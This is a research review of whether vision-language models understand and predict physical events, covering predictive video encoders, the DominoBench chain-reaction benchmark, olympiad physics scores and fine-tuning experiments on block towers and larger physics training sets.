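Training a model to predict hidden parts of a video is a form of built-in structure, and V-JEPA's results suggest that it can give the model physical information without captions or labels. The exact objective may matter less, since VideoMAE, which learns to fill in missing pixels, did about as well as V-JEPA in most of Punzo and colleagues' comparisons between encoders of equal size. VideoMAE's successor barely beat untrained networks in Garrido and colleagues' test, but that test used prediction errors, and a probe can find information in an encoder's vectors even when its prediction errors don't reveal it.

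Unlike a VLM, however, V-JEPA can't read a question or write an answer, so someone has to train a new probe for each task or compare surprise scores. Connecting it to a language model brings back the problem of unused information. Kim and colleagues quote Meta's result for a VLM built on V-JEPA 2, which got 44.5% of the Minimal Video Pairs right, only slightly better than the 40.2% scored by the best open model in the original study.

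Kim and colleagues also ran the closest thing so far to a direct test of built-in structure in VLMs. They trained four small models on the same schedule, using either V-JEPA or SigLIP as the encoder, with or without questions that require attention to change. The scores below are from an early stage of training and cover speed and direction questions in existing benchmarks.

| Encoder | Training | Speed | Direction |
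|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | Captions and ordinary questions | 34.0% | 39.9% |
| SigLIP | With questions about change | 45.4% | 40.0% |
| V-JEPA | Captions and ordinary questions | 32.4% | 59.7% |
| V-JEPA | With questions about change | 65.3% | 63.3% |

With ordinary training, the predictive encoder raises direction scores by 20 points but does not improve speed scores. Its advantage on speed appears only when training requires the language model to use it. For direction, the choice of encoder matters far more than the extra questions.

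V-JEPA and SigLIP have different objectives, but V-JEPA also processes frames together and was trained on different data. Processing frames together is probably not enough by itself. Kim and colleagues found a consistent pattern for reversed or mirrored motion in V-JEPA's vectors but not in those of ViCLIP, which also processes frames together but was trained on captions. Neither V-JEPA nor SigLIP has a mechanism for tracking individual objects, so these experiments don't show whether one would help with dominoes and collisions.

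## Do models fail to compute what happens next?

Even if a model's language part receives and uses accurate information about a scene, the model can still predict the wrong outcome, because some predictions require a calculation. Knowing how balls usually behave is enough to predict that one pushed off a table will fall, but predicting whether a ball will clear a gap takes a calculation when the outcome is close.

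### A ball at a tipping point

Suppose a drawing on a square grid shows a ball about to leave a ledge. It leaves horizontally at 3 squares per second and has to clear a gap to a rim one square lower. Gravity is 9.81 squares/s². Ignoring the ball's size, it falls one square in

t = √(2 × 1 / 9.81) ≈ 0.45 s

and in that time it travels 3 × 0.45 ≈ 1.35 squares. It clears a gap of 1.25 squares but not one of 1.50. Drawings of the two gaps look almost the same and have opposite correct answers, so they form a minimal pair.

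The formula is simple, but the speed has to be accurate. A model gets both drawings right only if it estimates the speed to be between 2.77 and 3.32 squares per second. If its estimate is lower, it predicts that the ball falls into both gaps, and if its estimate is higher, it predicts that the ball clears both.

A still image doesn't show speed, so the model has to work it out. Suppose the ball starts at 1.5 squares per second and first rolls down a slope half a square high. Some of the energy it gains goes into spinning, so for a solid disc

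v² = 1.5² + (4/3) × 9.81 × 0.5, which gives v ≈ 2.96

A model that leaves out the ball's spin would use 2 instead of 4/3, get a speed of 3.47 and wrongly predict that the ball clears the wider gap, even though it would have read the picture correctly and made no arithmetic mistakes.

A model can also use the right formula but estimate the speed only roughly. The table shows how often its answer would then be correct if its errors in the predicted distance follow a bell curve.

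| Typical error in the predicted distance | Correct answers across the two drawings |
|---|---|
| 0.1 squares | 89% |
| 0.25 squares | 69% |
| 0.5 squares | 60% |
| No calculation, same answer to both | 50% |

A model would also score 60% if it solved one pair in five exactly and gave the same answer to both drawings in each of the remaining pairs. A score slightly above 50% could therefore come from either poor estimates or missing calculations.

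### Chain reactions in DominoBench

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 models on side-view drawings in which a person pushes a ball and sets off a chain of three to five mechanisms, such as a ledge, a pit, a pendulum, a row of dominoes or a seesaw with spikes. Other people stand or lie along the way, and the model has to state who dies. The prompt explains the rules, including gravity, the density of wood and stone, the ball's starting speed, and the fact that any moving solid object kills a person it touches.

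The 854 drawings form 427 minimal pairs. The two drawings in a pair differ in one quantity, such as the width of a pit, by one to three grid steps. For lengths, each step is a quarter of a square. The difference changes the fate of exactly one person, whom Ferrara calls the deciding person. A physics simulator provides the correct answers. Ferrara kept a pair only if small changes in friction and elasticity left everyone's fate the same, and only if a short calculation agreed with the simulator on both drawings. These checks removed borderline cases whose outcome depended on details of the software.

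The models received four levels of hint, each in a fresh conversation:

1. No hint.
2. A general reminder to consider quantitative details.
3. A pointer to the deciding step.
4. The calculation for that step and the numbers it needs, but not the answer.

In one scene, a ball drops into a bucket on the left arm of a seesaw, and a person is lying on the ground under that arm. The pointer prompts the model to consider whether the ball can outweigh the counterweight. The top hint also gives the ball's mass (about 0.47), the distance from the pivot at which it lands (4.35 squares), and the turning effect that holds the empty seesaw's left arm up (about 1.85). The model then has to work out that 0.47 × 4.35 ≈ 2.04, which is more than 1.85, so the arm comes down on the person.

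The table shows results for nine of the 16 models that answered all 854 items. The "both drawings" columns count a pair only if the model got every person's fate right in both. A model that always gave the same answer to both drawings would score 50% on the deciding person and 0% on pairs.

| Model | Deciding person, no hint | Deciding person, top hint | Both drawings, no hint | Both drawings, top hint |
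|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75% | 81% | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 80% | 39% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 85% | 16% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 60% | 85% | 16% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 88% | 13% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59% | 82% | 16% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57% | 86% | 15% | 49% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (open) | 53% | 78% | 5% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 47% | 54% | 4% | 8% |

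Without a hint, the four Claude models did only slightly better than chance on the deciding person. They gave the same answer to both drawings in 50% to 69% of pairs. They were right 85% to 90% of the time about the people whose fate did not change, so they could follow the general course of a chain reaction. They mostly failed to detect that one quantity had crossed a threshold.

When the calculation was written out, the same models were right about the deciding person 82% to 86% of the time. The pointer alone helped less. On a subset of 124 items, it raised accuracy from 59% to 65% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 57% to 59% for Claude Haiku 5.5, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved more, from 58% to 73%.

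Ferrara also replaced the drawings with exact coordinates in text, so the models didn't have to read positions from pixels. The three Claude 5.5 models scored 57% to 59% with drawings and 60% to 64% with coordinates, and none changed by more than 6 points. Differences this small mean little, because Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 59% to 67% when Ferrara ran it a second time on the same drawings.

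Ferrara concludes that models fail at the "quantitative step" when predicting physical outcomes from a still image. On this view, the strongest models can use the quantity that decides the outcome when a hint provides it, but don't produce it themselves.

#### The GPT-6 models

This conclusion fits GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra less well. If a model gives the same answer for both drawings in a pair whenever it misses the difference between them, it must solve half the pairs to be right about the deciding person 75% of the time. It would need to solve only about a fifth to reach Claude Opus 5.5's 61%.

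In one mechanism, a ball with a notch cut out of it rolls over someone whose head sticks out of the floor. The person survives only if the notch faces down at that moment. To predict this, a model has to work out how far the ball has turned by dividing the distance it rolls by its circumference. Without a hint, the GPT-6 models got 91% and 93% of these cases right, while the Claude models got 49% to 57%. A model probably could not score above 90% without doing something close to this calculation.

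Ferrara ran the OpenAI models at high reasoning effort, which may have helped them. But GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at high effort and scored only 56% on the notched ball, so effort alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The top hint, which writes out the calculation, helped the GPT-6 models much less, and their scores fell on two mechanisms. In the jump, a ramp launches a ball towards a wall with a person behind it. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 91% without a hint to 74% with the calculation, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 93% to 72%. With about 140 items for this mechanism, drops this large are unlikely to be chance. The calculation is correct for every item, but it has separate cases for when the ball clears the wall and when it hits it. The two models may have abandoned a working method and applied the new one badly. On the pendulum, GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 67% to 60% and GPT-6 Astra from 65% to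 55%, though these smaller drops could be chance.

Other recent models also scored above the 57% to 61% range. On the 124-item subset, without a hint, Gemini 4 Argon was right about the deciding person 71% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 69% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Each score has a margin of error of about 8 points.

### Poor estimates or missing calculations?

The top hint gives the model a method and some of the numbers it needs. In the seesaw example, it includes the turning effect of the empty seesaw, which Ferrara measured in the simulator. To get that number from the drawing, a model would have to add up the contributions of the plank, bucket, spikes and counterweight. With the number supplied, it only has to multiply and compare, and all seven closed models that answered the full set scored 98% to 100% on seesaws. For a ledge or a pit, the hint gives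 the ball's speed on arrival.

The jump in accuracy could therefore come from the formula, from the numbers or from both. Ferrara acknowledges that the study did not measure how well models estimate these numbers without help. Testing models with a hint that gives only the numbers, and separately with one that gives only the formula, would distinguish the effects of the two.

The results for each mechanism provide some evidence. What happens at a ledge, pit, jump or pendulum depends on a speed, but what happens with dominoes depends on lengths that the drawing shows. A falling domino reaches the next one only if the gap is shorter than the domino is tall. If missing speeds were the main problem, models should do better on dominoes than on ledges.

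| Mechanism | What decides the outcome | Claude Opus 5.5, no hint | Claude Opus 5.5, top hint | GPT-6.1 Sol, no hint | GPT-6.1 Sol, top hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | Speed and lengths | 82% | 98% | 89% | 94% |
| Pit | Speed and lengths | 70% | 93% | 74% | 92% |
| Jump | Speed and lengths | 70% | 72% | 91% | 74% |
| Pendulum | Speed and lengths | 51% | 68% | 67% | 60% |
| Notched ball | Lengths | 57% | 94% | 93% | 95% |
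| Dominoes | Lengths | 49% | 78% | 52% | 60% |
| Seesaw | Weights and lengths | 61% | 99% | 67% | 98% |

Instead, Claude Opus 5.5 did best on ledges and worst on dominoes. Without a hint, all seven closed models scored between 49% and 55% on dominoes. Missing speeds can't explain this, so the domino results support Ferrara's conclusion, but they don't show that arithmetic is the obstacle. A domino that falls across a gap nearly as long as it is tall hits the next one close to its foot, and a model might reasonably predict that the next one will stay standing. The error would then come more from a wrong rule about toppling than from bad arithmetic. The pairs for different mechanisms may also lie at different distances from the point where the outcome changes, so comparisons between mechanisms are rough.

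The text-only results are also weaker evidence than they seem against poor perception as an explanation. If a model ignores the width of a gap, giving it the exact width as "1.50" in the text instead of showing it in a drawing won't help. Misreading might matter more for a model that does the calculation, and Ferrara didn't run the GPT-6 models in text-only mode. The drawings are also far easier to measure than an ordinary video, since they have clean lines, a visible grid and no depth.

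Results from another benchmark, *The Flip Test* (2026), point more towards poor estimates. It compares models on images of scenes near a tipping point. A model that ignored the quantity that decides the outcome would give the same answer as that quantity changed, while one that measured and calculated perfectly would switch its answer exactly at the threshold. The VLMs switched too early and only gradually, which suggests that they used the quantity but estimated it imprecisely. Imprecise estimates may be the main problem when one simple event decides the outcome, but in DominoBench's longer chains a model first has to find the deciding quantity.

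If a model can only roughly estimate an outcome, it should give a probability near 50% when the case is close. The four Claude models tested on the full set rarely did. Without a hint, they put the deciding person's chance of death at 80% or more, or at 20% or less, in 63% to 76% of items. They were right in only 59% to 63% of those items.

Ferrara did not test people, so we don't know whether a score of 60% is poor by human standards. *Foresight at the Event Boundary* (2026) found that people who see a single frame often anticipate what happens next, but that several outcomes can seem plausible to them. If people predict by running a rough simulation, as Battaglia and colleagues proposed, they should also do badly at a glance when the outcome depends on a quarter of a square. A physics student with a calculator and enough time would probably do much better. That is the fairer comparison,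 because the prompt asks models to work through the chain step by step.

### Choosing what to measure

DominoBench gives a model everything it needs in the drawing and the rules. In other situations, a quantity such as mass is unknown, and the model has to recognise the need to measure it. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when they need another measurement and which one would settle the question.

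The problems involve a sliding block, a bouncing object or a mass on a spring. Each problem has two unknown properties, and the prompt lists two possible values for each property. An image shows the result of one experiment, which reveals one of the properties. The model can then answer straight away or request another test at a penalty.

For the block, the question is whether it will slide past a mark after a push with a known impulse J (force multiplied by time). The push gives a block of mass m a speed of J/m, and friction then stops it after a distance of

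d = J² / (2μgm²)

where μ is the coefficient of friction. Mass matters here because the same push gives a heavier block less speed. If J is 2 N·s, the mass is 1 or 2 kg, and the mark is at 0.34 m, the possibilities are as follows.

| Friction shown in the image | Distance if 1 kg | Distance if 2 kg | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.04 m | 0.51 m | Answer "yes", since both pass the mark |
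| 0.3 | 0.68 m | 0.17 m | Measure the mass |

The two rows form a minimal pair. Saha and colleagues built 288 such pairs from 144 sets of physical values and tested six older open models with 2.2 to 32 billion parameters. When the models had to choose immediately, they chose the same action for both images in 95.1% to 100% of pairs. No model chose correctly for both images in more than 0.3% of pairs.

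When the models could first write up to two sentences of reasoning, they chose the same action for both images less often, in 70.8% to 93.8% of pairs. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, chose correctly for both images in only 5.9% of pairs, which is within the margin of error of the 4% expected from picking at random among the five available actions. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose to measure a single property on a question that was still open, 83.5% of the time it wasted the measurement on the property that was already known.

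The models also failed at the physics, so these results don't isolate a failure to choose the right measurement. In a control, Saha and colleagues gave both properties as numbers and asked only whether the object would pass the threshold. They had planned to require 75% accuracy from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on this control, but it scored 49.6%, and no other model did much better. A model that can't work out the two distances can't tell whether they fall on the same side of the threshold. The researchers continued anyway and describe their analysis as exploratory.

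The answer limits make the calculation result hard to interpret too. A model that had to answer directly could write at most 16 tokens, too few to work through the formula for d. One model, Pixtral, often began a derivation and ran out of tokens, so it scored 0.1% on the control. With room for brief reasoning, it scored 45.5%. The study therefore provides little evidence about current models that can reason at length.

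It does help to explain the bottom row of the first DominoBench table. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was tested in both studies. It read the position of a mark on a ruler to within 5% in 83.7% of cases, but correctly chose which of two property values the measurement implied only 53.5% of the time. On DominoBench, it reached only 54% even with the calculation written out. For this older and smaller model, turning readings into physical quantities is difficult in itself. The larger closed models usually handle that step once they have the formula and the numbers.

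### The contrast with written physics problems

Leading models now do very well on written physics problems far harder than that of a ball crossing a gap. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on recent science olympiads. On the theory exam of the July 2026 International Physics Olympiad, six models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 29.75 out of 30. In 2025, a gold medal required 23.4 points and the best human contestant scored 29.2. Four models also got full marks on the theory exam of the 2026 USA Physics Olympiad.

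An AI model graded these answers using the official marking schemes. On the 2025 exams, this method gave totals within one point of those given by human medallists. Memorised solutions are also unlikely to explain the July scores, because all 14 models were released before that exam, although companies can update a model after release. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) reports full marks in all five runs on the previous year's exam, but those problems were public before the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was released.

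An exam version of the ledge problem might ask how far a ball travels if it leaves a ledge at 3 m/s and falls 1 m. This wording identifies the relevant quantities, gives their values and makes it obvious that a calculation is needed. DominoBench asks only who dies. The same formula applies, but the model first has to notice that the gap matters and work out the speed.

Breaking a problem into parts also makes it easier for models. Olympiad problems consist of sub-questions that each lead towards the next. When Zhao, Shi and colleagues gave four models one sub-question at a time instead of the whole problem, scores rose in all 16 comparisons. On the 2025 physics exam, GPT-5.5's score rose from 20.8 to 25.6 points. Answering each part separately may also give a model more room to reason, so having the steps laid out may not explain the whole gain.

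Reading diagrams seems to be a smaller obstacle in these exams. On 12 sub-questions from physics, chemistry and biology that depend on an image, models averaged 72.8% with the original image, 71.7% with an accurate description and 49.9% with neither. Twelve questions are too few to show much about physics alone, but the difference between drawings and coordinates in DominoBench was also small.

Models do not find all written physics this easy. In *PhysScope* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.1% on the PhysAlign problems when it answered directly, and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 37.5% of 1,024 undergraduate problems with diagrams. Strict grading may explain some of the lost marks. Ansari and colleagues reviewed another test and found that strict grading had greatly understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. But Liu and colleagues also describe real errors. In one problem, a rope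 makes an angle of 30° at the first position and 53° at the second. The model read the diagram, represented the second position correctly and chose a suitable equation for it, but then used 30° in that equation instead of 53°.

Mak and colleagues describe a related error with a hanging object. Several models gave the correct rule, that the object turns until its centre of mass is below the pivot, but predicted the wrong direction because they located its mass incorrectly in the picture.

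Research problems remain much harder. The top model listed on Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 35.7% on 71 unpublished challenges that Epoch AI describes as modelled on entry-level research projects. Models therefore still have limits in physics, but predicting whether a ball will cross a gap requires only school mechanics.

The olympiad scores make it unlikely that the strongest models fail on such scenes because they don't know how objects fall. But GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were not tested on DominoBench, so the contrast is partly between different models. The closest match tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a later model than GPT-5.5 and was right about the deciding person 59% of the time without a hint. A more direct test would give one model the same DominoBench scenes twice, first asking who dies and then asking exam-style questions about how fast the ball is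 moving when it reaches the gap and how far it will travel. If the model answered the exam questions correctly but still got the deaths wrong, it would be failing to recognise which calculation the scene required.

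## Can training supply the missing physics?

If a model lacks physical knowledge, training on physical events should help, and the improvement should carry over to new situations that follow the same laws. A gain on the trained task alone is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned a shortcut that works only there. PhysBench's examples, EscherVerse's focused training sets and PriorPair's matched videos all raised scores on questions like those in training, but PriorPair's gain did not carry over to IntPhys 2.

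### Learning from answers and from trial and error

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model questions with correct answers and adjusts its parameters to make those answers more likely. Reinforcement learning lets the model try answers, scores each one and makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends on an answer's effect in an environment, such as whether a tower stands after the model moves a block, the model learns from interaction. Some cognitive scientists think children similarly learn how objects behave by handling them as well as watching them.

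A common method of reinforcement learning, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model judges one tower 16 times, with 12 right answers (reward 1) and 4 wrong ones (reward 0). The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training then makes the right answer more likely. If all 16 answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that tower.

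### Training on block towers

In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) first used supervised fine-tuning to train two small versions of Qwen2-VL on 10,000 simulated images at a time. In one task, the models had to judge whether a pictured tower of two to seven blocks would fall. In the other, they were shown a pyramid with one red block and had to judge whether any other blocks would fall if the red one were not there.

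Before training, the models did about as well as guessing. Afterwards, the larger one scored between 61% and 91% on the kinds of towers or pyramids it had trained on, depending on the number of blocks. People averaged 63% on towers and 72% on pyramids. But no model trained on one task did well on the other.

The smallest pyramid shows why this is surprising. It has two blocks at the bottom and one on top, and the red block is always one of the bottom two. Without it, the top block rests only on the other bottom block, so the question is whether a two-block tower will stand. In both tasks "yes" means that blocks would fall, so a reversed answer format can't explain the failure.

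A model trained on a mixture of the two tasks did well on both and coped somewhat better with photographs of real wooden towers, which suggests that varied training helps. But training on more accurate answers doesn't always improve transfer. A model trained on people's judgements of the simulated towers, which were right only 63.5% of the time, did better on the photographs than one trained on the correct answers. This may be because people respond to visible cues, such as how crooked a tower looks, that also work in photographs.

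### Does interaction help?

Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, then compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Their simulated towers consist of equal cubes in a neat stack, with one block out of place. In one set of images the top block is off-centre, and in the other a block lies on the floor beside the tower. The model has to do one of four things:

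- judge whether a tower with an off-centre top block is stable
- move the top block sideways to the most stable position
- move the side block sideways until it is in line with the tower
- move the side block sideways and up onto the tower.

The first two tasks both depend on how far the top cube is off-centre. A cube stays on an identical cube as long as its centre is above the lower cube, so a 10 cm cube stands if it is 4 cm off-centre and falls if it is 6 cm off. To centre it, the model has to move it back by the same 4 or 6 cm.

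In the interactive version, the model proposes 16 moves for each image and receives a reward for each move. If d is the distance from the best position, the reward for a sideways move is 20e^(−d²) when the tower stands and 2e^(−d²) − 2 when it doesn't. The non-interactive version shows the model the best move instead. Each model trained for 10,000 steps on one task, and the researchers then tested it on all four.

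In the table, percentages are accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The other scores are average rewards, with a maximum of 20.

| Trained to | Tested on | GRPO | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge stability | The same task | 94.3% | 96.9% |
| Move the top block sideways | The same task | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Move the top block sideways | Judging stability | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Move the top block sideways | Moving the side block sideways | −0.2 | −0.3 |
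| Move the side block sideways | Moving the top block sideways | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Move the side block sideways and up | Moving the side block sideways | 5.4 | 19.3 |

Both methods brought scores on the trained tasks close to perfect, but little of the improvement carried over to other tasks. The transfer that did occur was mostly between tasks with the same kind of image. The high score in the last row is unsurprising because moving a block sideways and up includes moving it sideways. The GRPO model scored lower there partly because it often gave two numbers when only one was needed.

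The models failed completely when they had to switch between moving the side block and moving the top block. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues describe these as the same task with different distances, so the models had not learned a general link between a distance in the image and the number to answer with. But this failure is weak evidence about whether the models understand physics, because the task only requires moving a block to the middle of the picture, which a model could do without knowing why towers fall.

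The transfer from moving the top block to judging stability is more relevant, and here GRPO did better than supervised training, although the paper's text gives 62.4% for both methods while its tables give 78.8% for GRPO. The reward may explain the difference, because it drops sharply at the point where the tower falls, whereas a list of best moves doesn't show where that point is. But GRPO had no such advantage in the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, where only supervised training produced some transfer. The researchers conclude that interaction has no reliable benefit.

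After training on simulated stability, the models correctly judged 60% (GRPO) and 59% (supervised) of 100 photographs of real towers. With so few photographs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so neither score is clearly better than guessing.

The experiment also tests only a narrow form of interaction. The model makes one move and gets a number back, but never sees the tower stand or fall. The researchers therefore tried a longer version, in which the model sees a block and two given moves with their results before choosing the final move. Qwen3-VL-8B learned this task too, but could not then do the original single-image version, and training on the single-image version did not help with the longer one. The model also did not choose the earlier moves, so it could not run its own experiments as a child can.

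### What the models had learned

Before any of this training, probes could decode both a tower's stability and its top block's offset from Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers note that a few pixels along the image's centre line are enough to determine stability. Training taught the model to use this information for each trained task, but mostly not for the others.

A further experiment suggests that learning to move a block taught the models something useful for judging stability that didn't show up in an immediate transfer test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had shown even less transfer than Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers gave versions of it that had learned to move the top block 100 more steps of supervised training, on judging stability. Versions that had learned the block task through supervised training then reached 78% to 84%, and those that had learned it through GRPO reached 59% to 75%. A model without the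 earlier training scored lower after the same 100 steps, even though it was using the right answer format by then.

Longer training on one task made the models more specialised. With 2,000 steps of GRPO on moving the top block, the model reached 74.9% after the extra stability training, but with 10,000 steps it reached only 58.8%. Extending GRPO to 48,000 steps removed the little immediate transfer the model had shown.

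Qwen2.5-VL-7B was also trained with GRPO, first on moving the side block and then on judging off-centre towers. Afterwards it could still do both tasks, apart from some formatting errors. Although it had practised giving a distance and had seen towers with an off-centre top block, it could not combine the two to move the top block.

### What larger training programmes achieve

Ten thousand pictures of coloured blocks give a model very little experience, but developers have since trained VLMs on millions of examples from the physical world. Three of their models started from ordinary VLMs that the developers also tested, so we can compare scores before and after this training. *PhysBrain 1.5* starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, and the smaller model in NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason1* (2025) starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model in *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts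 from Qwen3.5-4B.

| Type of test | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial and embodied | PhysBrain 1.5 | Average of 28 benchmarks | 59.5 | 72.5 |
| Spatial and embodied | Cosmos-Reason1-7B | Robot, human and driving tasks | 50.8 | 67.3 |
| Physics, similar to training | Cosmos-Reason1-7B | Does an object vanish? | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Physics, similar to training | Cosmos-Reason1-7B | Is the video reversed? | 50.2 | 64.5 |
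| Physics, separate benchmark | OmniFysics-Nano-V2 | PhysBench | 48.0 | 50.1 |
| Physics, separate benchmark | OmniFysics-Nano-V2 | QuantiPhy | 27.9 | 40.8 |

#### Spatial and embodied tasks

PhysBrain 1.5, from September 2026, changes both the data and the training objective. The DeepCybo Team took the physical part of the model's pre-training data from about 30,000 hours of video of people doing everyday tasks. From this video, the model learns to produce written answers, the path of a person's wrist over the next 16 time steps, and a future image of the scene with a depth map and an outline of the hands and arms.

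Software converts all of these outputs into tokens, and the model learns them with one objective:

loss = −Σ log p(next token, given everything before it)

The sum covers only the tokens of the requested output. An image of the next moment has to show where a moving cup ends up, which a caption can leave out. The images are coarse, though, with one colour token for each square of 8 × 8 pixels.

The average of 72.5 is close to GPT-6 Astra's 73.3, although the team ran that model with little reasoning. But the 28 benchmarks cover recognition, spatial relations, planning, pointing and drawing paths, and none is mainly about predicting falls or collisions. Three of them, MindCube, VLABench and EgoPlan-Bench2, account for 31% of the total gain over Qwen3-VL-8B. The fine-tuning data include material from the same three projects, so part of the gain may come from practice on similar questions. On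 MVBench, a general video test, the score fell from 68.5 to 66.1.

The team shows selected examples of the predicted movements and future images but doesn't report a version trained without these predictions, so we can't tell whether the predictions contributed to the gain. Many of them may depend more on what a person or robot intends than on physics. If the instruction is to lift a pot, a model can draw two arms reaching for it without predicting how heavy the pot is or whether it will tip.

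NVIDIA trained Cosmos-Reason1 on about 3.7 million examples, then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with about 30,000 multiple-choice questions. Its gains on embodied tasks were largest where the test resembled the training data. On questions about robot videos from BridgeData V2, which was also a source of training data, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 73.5%. On RoboFail, the only one of the six embodied tests without training data from the same source, it rose from 57.6% to 62.0%. NVIDIA attributes the small gain on RoboFail mainly to a lack of similar training examples. The test has only 100 questions, so the gain could also be due to chance.

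*Cosmos 3* (2026) describes NVIDIA's newer models, which answer questions and also generate video. After training that included about 1.1 million automatically labelled driving videos, the larger model scores 79.3 on driving questions, compared with 40.7 for Qwen3-VL-32B. On general visual questions, it scores 73.7 and Qwen3-VL-32B scores 72.8. Cosmos 3 uses separate parameters for answering questions and for generating video, so learning to generate video need not improve its answers. The training data include human ratings of whether generated videos look physically plausible, but NVIDIA's summary of results has no separate score for physical prediction.

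#### Physics tests similar to the training data

Cosmos-Reason1's average score on three tasks testing what NVIDIA calls intuitive physics rose from 42.1% to 81.5%. The largest gain, from 27.2% to 94.0%, was on a jigsaw puzzle made from pieces of an image, which requires no physics. The other two tasks are closer to physics. In one, the model has to notice when an object disappears from a simulated table while the camera moves. In the other, it has to tell whether a video is playing backwards.

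NVIDIA used new clips for the test but made them the same way as the training clips. The results therefore show that a VLM can learn these tasks, but not that it would notice a missing object in a different kind of scene. Reversed videos remained difficult even after training on tens of thousands of clips.

On NVIDIA's broader test of physical common sense, the score rose from 47.4% to 56.2%. This test isn't fully separate from the training data either. NVIDIA collected 5,737 questions and chose 604 for the test. The remaining 5,133 match the number of common-sense questions it used for reinforcement learning. About half of the test questions concern time, such as the order of events or the camera's movement.

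#### Physics tests from other groups

The most useful results on physical prediction come from OmniFysics-Nano-V2, because Liu, Han and colleagues tested the model on other groups' benchmarks and measured what the physics data contributed. They used two kinds of physics data. The static data label objects in photographs with their material and properties such as mass, density and friction. A commercial AI model estimates these values, and software checks them against a reference list of 1,209 object-material combinations. The dynamic data describe what is seen and heard in video clips and explain the physics behind the events.

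After supervised training, the researchers used GRPO in two stages. They kept only questions on which four trial answers did not all receive the same reward, since the model would have learned nothing from the others. The first stage rewarded correct final answers, and the second also rewarded identifying the right physical properties and materials.

The finished model scored only 2 points higher on PhysBench than the VLM it started from. The physics data seem to have contributed little to this gain. After supervised training alone, the model scored 46.7% with these data and 46.0% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scores are below the original model's 48.0%.

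The physics data helped much more on QuantiPhy, raising the score from 30.2 to 38.7 before reinforcement learning. Most of this gain came from the static data, since removing them lowered the score to 31.3, while removing the dynamic data lowered it only to 37.1. Because models can earn points on QuantiPhy without the video, training on typical properties may have improved the model's guesses more than its ability to measure motion. Testing both versions without the video would show whether it did.

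On FysicsEval, a benchmark from the same research group, the "prediction" score rose from 24.0 to 45.1. The label is misleading, because the task seems to consist of estimating properties such as density and friction, which the model learns from the static data. The gain is good evidence that training can add physical knowledge about objects, but it doesn't show that the model became better at predicting what happens next.

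### Too little variety or the wrong design?

Missing physical knowledge could still explain the failures even when training transfers poorly, because the training may never have taught that knowledge in a general form. A model that sees 10,000 similar towers can succeed by learning the positions of a few pixels. There are two main views on how to get models past such shortcuts.

The first is that models need more varied data. A shortcut that works for one kind of tower fails when the training also includes pyramids, photographs and other scenes, so the model is more likely to learn the rule they share. The better results after mixed training on towers and pyramids support this view. Cosmos-Reason1's small gain on RoboFail also fits it, but we would expect the same gain if the model could only learn each task separately.

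The second view is that the architecture or training objective is wrong. A standard VLM has no built-in structure that makes it represent a block as an object with a position, a weight and a support, in a form it can reuse in every task. This would explain why the model trained to give distances and judge off-centre towers could not combine the two skills. But two tasks provide very little variety, and Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained only small sets of added parameters, so training the whole model might have produced a different result.

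The larger programmes don't separate the effects of training data and model design. PhysBrain 1.5 changed the data and the objective together, while Cosmos-Reason1 and OmniFysics-Nano-V2 added data and rewards without comparing the result with a matched model of a different design. Kim and colleagues found that speed judgements improved most when they changed both the encoder and the training questions. This suggests that the variety of training data and the model's design both matter, but the finding concerns the perception of motion, not its causes.

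A decisive experiment would vary both factors and test whether the models can apply a physical law from their training to a new kind of scene. Balance would suit this because towers, seesaws, shelves and leaning ladders all depend on where an object's weight lies relative to its support. Researchers could start from one base model and train two versions, a standard VLM and one that also tracks objects or predicts future states. Each would train on 10,000 examples drawn from one, four or sixteen kinds of scene. The test would use a kind of scene absent from training, such as a crate hanging over the edge of a lorry, with minimal pairs in which a small shift of the crate changes the answer.

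| Result on the new scene | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The standard model improves steadily as training becomes more varied | Too little variety was the main problem |
| The standard model stays near chance, while the other improves on the same data | The design was the main problem |
| Both improve with variety, but the second model needs fewer kinds of scene | Both matter |
| Neither improves | The training was too limited, or something else is missing |

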